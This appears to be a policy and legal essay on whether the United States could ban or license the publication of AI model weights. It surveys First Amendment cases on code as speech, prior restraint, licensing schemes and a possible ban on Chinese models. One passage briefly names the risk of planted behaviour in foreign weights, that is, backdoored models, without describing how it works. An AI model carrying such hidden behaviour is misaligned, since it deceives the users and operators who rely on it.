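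Of the options, only a ban on publishing any frontier model's weights would try to keep dangerous abilities behind monitored services. If a model could reliably help an amateur cause thousands of deaths, keeping it out of circulation would justify even large losses to research and business. The evidence so far doesn't describe such a model. UK AISI and CAISI found Chinese open models that could attack small, weakly defended networks but were well behind the best closed models.

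A ban by the United States alone would also fail at its main purpose while Chinese developers kept publishing. Even within the United States, officials couldn't eliminate private copies without searching people's computers. NTIA recognized in 2024 that risks would persist if other countries with capable developers didn't adopt similar restrictions, so China's draft limits on exporting frontier weights may matter more than any American ban. Uren doubts that Beijing will stay comfortable with developers publishing powerful hacking tools for anyone to use. If both governments restricted the most dangerous releases for their own reasons, developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, could still publish but would have much less to build on.

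## Does the First Amendment protect the publication of weights?

If the US banned the publication of weights, developers would probably challenge the ban in court, arguing that posting a file of weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. No US court appears to have ruled on that argument. The closest precedents, which concern ordinary computer code, suggest that developers have no general right to publish weights but could still defeat a law that is based on weak evidence or targets the opinions a model expresses.

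### How judges test a limit on speech

A judge first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it doesn't, the law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and almost any safety rule would pass. If it does, the test depends on why the law restricts the speech.

A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary. Most such laws fail this test. A law that restricts speech for some other reason faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a state ban on pictures of cannabis in public service announcements, which would face strict scrutiny,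 while a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. would face only intermediate scrutiny.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order against publishing weights would likewise become pointless once someone else posted a copy.

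### Code as speech

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, including posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or the paper describing it. He sued, and in 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The majority also objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no meaningful review by a court.

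The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a machine runs, because nobody had shown how people used it to communicate. Mark and Scher overstate this as a refusal to protect object code. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened, so the ruling that people most often cite for the slogan "code is speech" binds no court.

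In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. But it called for only intermediate scrutiny, because code also does something when a computer runs it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

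*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, which Eric Corley had posted as both source and object code. The Second Circuit accepted that both could be speech, since a programmer can learn something from either. It still ruled against Corley because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, rather than the information the code conveyed to readers, and the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

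These rulings all recognize that code can be both expressive and functional. A programmer can read it to learn an algorithm, and a computer can run it. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Otherwise, the court reasoned, laws against spreading computer viruses would be suspect too. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, had challenged a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents.

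The publisher has to show that its use of the code communicates something. The Third Circuit told judges to look at the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files contained or expressed, and it had declined a chance to add those details.

### Do weights express anything?

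Weights fit these precedents less easily than source code does, because hardly anyone reads them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) prints the source code of a toy model next to a list of weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein concludes that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

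Rozenshtein argues that publishing weights doesn't count as speech just because researchers learn a great deal from them. He borrows an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr that letting someone take apart a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make distributing padlocks a form of speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough for protection, the First Amendment would cover everything.

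This answer is convincing for a commercial release like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which most recipients download to run. It is less convincing for releases from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models so that other researchers can study them. The Third Circuit's test depends on purpose and audience, so a court that applied it might treat the institute's release as speech and Moonshot's as the delivery of a product.

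Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they think it probably does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with each other. If they are right, Congress could restrict a file of weights much more easily than a paper explaining how to produce one.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes nearly the opposite view. He regards algorithms as instructions, which courts let governments regulate fairly freely, and weights as data that represent a huge body of human speech. Developers decide what goes into that body and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. A model trained only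 on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's, and Paradis thinks the difference reflects the developers' editorial judgment. He limits the claim to language models, excluding models of protein folding, for example.

Paradis also points out that unreadable numbers can still contain speech. A digital photograph is unreadable until software decodes it, yet the First Amendment covers photographs. The experiments that extracted nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B support him, but a developer would be unwise to rely on them in court, because it would be admitting that its weights contain a copyrighted book.

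The comparison with a photograph is also weak because a photograph decodes into one picture, which its maker chose, while a language model can argue for either side of almost any question, depending on the prompt. Paradis accepts that weights don't convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but he finds no rule that speech must do so. In *Moody*, however, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that when a company leaves decisions to AI, those decisions may be too far removed from any person's own expression to be protected. Paradis's argument is strongest against a law that interferes with editorial choices, such as a ban on models trained on MSNBC transcripts. It is much weaker against a limit on models' hacking ability, which leaves a developer free to give its model any political outlook.

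Weights could also get indirect protection as equipment for speaking and listening. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, although ink is not speech. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield describe AI systems as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech. They would usually apply intermediate scrutiny. They note that a state can ban outdoor fires in a dry year even if the ban temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

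People disagree about how much protection listeners' rights should add. Salib argues elsewhere that a model's answers are nobody's speech, and that courts should review limits on them roughly as they review limits on loudspeakers. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the First Amendment protects the answers, because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. But even a strong right to a model's answers doesn't establish a right to its weights. As Rozenshtein notes, most people use models in the cloud and never need a copy of the weights. Someone who wants a private or modified model needs one, but a court applying intermediate scrutiny would ask whether people still had other good ways to get information, and they would have many.

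Treating weights as a tool seems to fit the precedents best. It explains why the government could not ban a model because it criticises the president, but might be able to restrict one because it breaks into computers. The table shows how the choice of theory would affect three possible laws.

| Law | Weights have no protection | Weights are a tool for speech | Weights are speech in their own right |
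|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights above a capability threshold | Valid | Probably valid, with good evidence of danger | Uncertain; the threshold would have to be narrow |
| Licence before release | Valid | Probably valid, with clear standards and access to a court | Valid only with strong procedural safeguards |
| Ban on Chinese models | Valid | Depends on the reason for it | Doubtful, especially if the reason is propaganda |

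### A ban above a capability threshold

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish the weights of any model that can take over a specified simulated network without human help. The government would argue, as it did successfully in *Corley*, that the law targets what the file does when a computer runs it. If a court agreed and applied intermediate scrutiny, the government would still need evidence that the harms are real and that the law would directly reduce them, as the Supreme Court required in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994).

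Test results like the ones UK and US officials published for Kimi K3 could help show a real danger. The second requirement is harder to meet if an equally capable Chinese model is already online, because the ban would stop an American publisher without taking the capability away from anyone. The same threshold might therefore be constitutional one year and vulnerable the next. A limit of 10^26 training operations would be easier to challenge from the start, since it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

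How officials measure the danger also affects the level of scrutiny. Testers who check whether a model breaks into a network are judging its conduct. But if testers read the model's answers about biological weapons, Mark and Scher warn that a court may decide the law depends on content and apply strict scrutiny. They think such a law could still survive, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful legal training to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

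*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* probably gives the government only limited help. The Court stressed that the ban on supporting foreign terrorist groups covered only work done for those groups or in coordination with them, and left people free to speak independently. A developer that posts weights publicly isn't coordinating with anyone. However, the decision does show that judges will accept informed predictions about national security, and the government would have to rely on such predictions if it restricted weights out of concern about a model's future misuse.

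If weights count as speech, a court order or official letter that forbids a particular release in advance would be a prior restraint. The government would have a heavier burden to justify it than to justify a criminal penalty after publication, which is normally not a prior restraint.

### A licence before release

A licensing law forbids publication until an official agrees. The leading case on such laws is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors, as Maryland law required. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that a film-licensing scheme needs these safeguards:

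- The censor must either grant the licence or go to court, and must prove there that the film is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Later cases added to these rules and limited them. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court required narrow, objective and definite standards for granting a permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a permit for using a park does not need the *Freedman* procedures if officials ignore what the speakers plan to say. Mark and Scher conclude that a content-neutral licence needs no procedural safeguards, which goes slightly too far, because the Court still required standards clear enough to guide the official and let a judge review the decision.

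A licence that depends on a model's measured hacking ability looks more like the park permit than the film licence. A developer would reply that a park permit only controls when and where people can speak, while refusing a licence for weights stops their publication altogether. It is unclear which comparison a court would choose.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that lawmakers needn't wait to learn whether weights are speech. He thinks the answer is unclear, but that any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because if weights are speech and the law lacks those protections, a court could strike down the whole scheme, perhaps just when officials need it most. If weights are not speech, the government will have faced some unnecessary deadlines and hearings.

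Under a scheme built on *Freedman*, an agency would publish its capability thresholds, have perhaps 30 days to test a model, and have to prove its case to a judge if it wanted to block the release. Many licensing laws approve an application automatically when officials miss the deadline. That is tolerable for a film, which a court can later order out of cinemas, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. For weights, Congress could instead require the agency to ask a judge for more time and explain the delay. Judges would also need a way to hear classified evidence in private.

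The Trump administration's handling of closed models in 2026 had few of these features. It has not published its review framework, and Commerce's June letter to Anthropic gave no criteria for restoring access. The June executive order rejects mandatory preclearance, but Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that this rejection means nothing if officials can severely restrict a model that skipped the review.

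In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated informal government pressure as censorship. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, though it had no power to ban anything itself. A developer of open weights that received similar warnings could cite the case, but it would first have to persuade the court that publishing weights is speech.

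### A ban aimed at Chinese models

A ban on Chinese models would raise different issues because it would depend on who made the weights. Moonshot probably could not challenge it on First Amendment grounds, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American hosts and users could sue instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The decision rested on Americans' right to receive the material, so the foreign authors' rights didn't matter.

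The government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold the app. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that officials' arguments against Chinese AI in July 2026 were nearly identical to those used against TikTok. But the Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because the app collected data on 170 million Americans. That concern about data collection would support restricting DeepSeek's own app, but not a copy of K3 running on a server in Ohio.

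A better argument for banning the weights is the risk of planted behaviour. A ban on that basis would target the weights' function and would probably get intermediate scrutiny at most, though the government would need evidence that the danger was real. The argument that Chinese models spread Beijing's opinions is legally riskier. Mark and Scher note that DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, but a law that banned a model for how it handles questions about Chinese history would be based on content, and a court that followed *Lamont* would probably apply strict scrutiny. These objections hardly affect the order removing DeepSeek from federal agencies, because the government has much more freedom to choose software for its own offices.

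### What a test case would have to settle

The AI lawsuits so far have concerned other questions. Legion LegalTech's abandoned suit was about the Commerce Department's statutory powers, and *xAI v. Bonta* is about forcing a company to disclose information, not stopping it from publishing a model.

Several other cases concern model outputs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. In September 2026, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on technology that makes sexualised images of real people. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a dispute over whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI from a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack. A ruling that outputs are speech would strengthen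 the argument for protecting weights as a tool for producing speech, but a court could accept that argument and still uphold a limit on publishing them.

The Supreme Court may address code before weights. In its August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code that shows further signs of expressiveness, and argues that the appeals courts now disagree. On September 25, Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court had told New Jersey to respond. That suggests at least one justice is interested, but the Court rejects most petitions even after asking for a response. Even if it took the case and ruled for the company, developers would still have to show that weights, which are harder to read than most code, communicate something.

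A test case over weights would need a plaintiff whom the law stops from publishing, such as an American developer with a finished model. The judge would have to decide whether publishing the model is speech, a tool for speech or neither, and whether the law targets the model's abilities or its ideas. To avoid Defense Distributed's mistake, the developer would need to describe in detail who uses the weights and what they learn from them. The government would need test results showing what dangers the model adds to those posed by models already online.

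The time a lawsuit takes would favour the government. In an earlier case that Defense Distributed brought over federal export rules, the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to let the company post its gun files while the lawsuit continued. As *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains, nobody could recall the files once they were online, so the majority put national security ahead of a temporary loss of speech. That reasoning applies at least as well to weights. A developer might have to win its case before it could publish, and by then its model could be years out of date.
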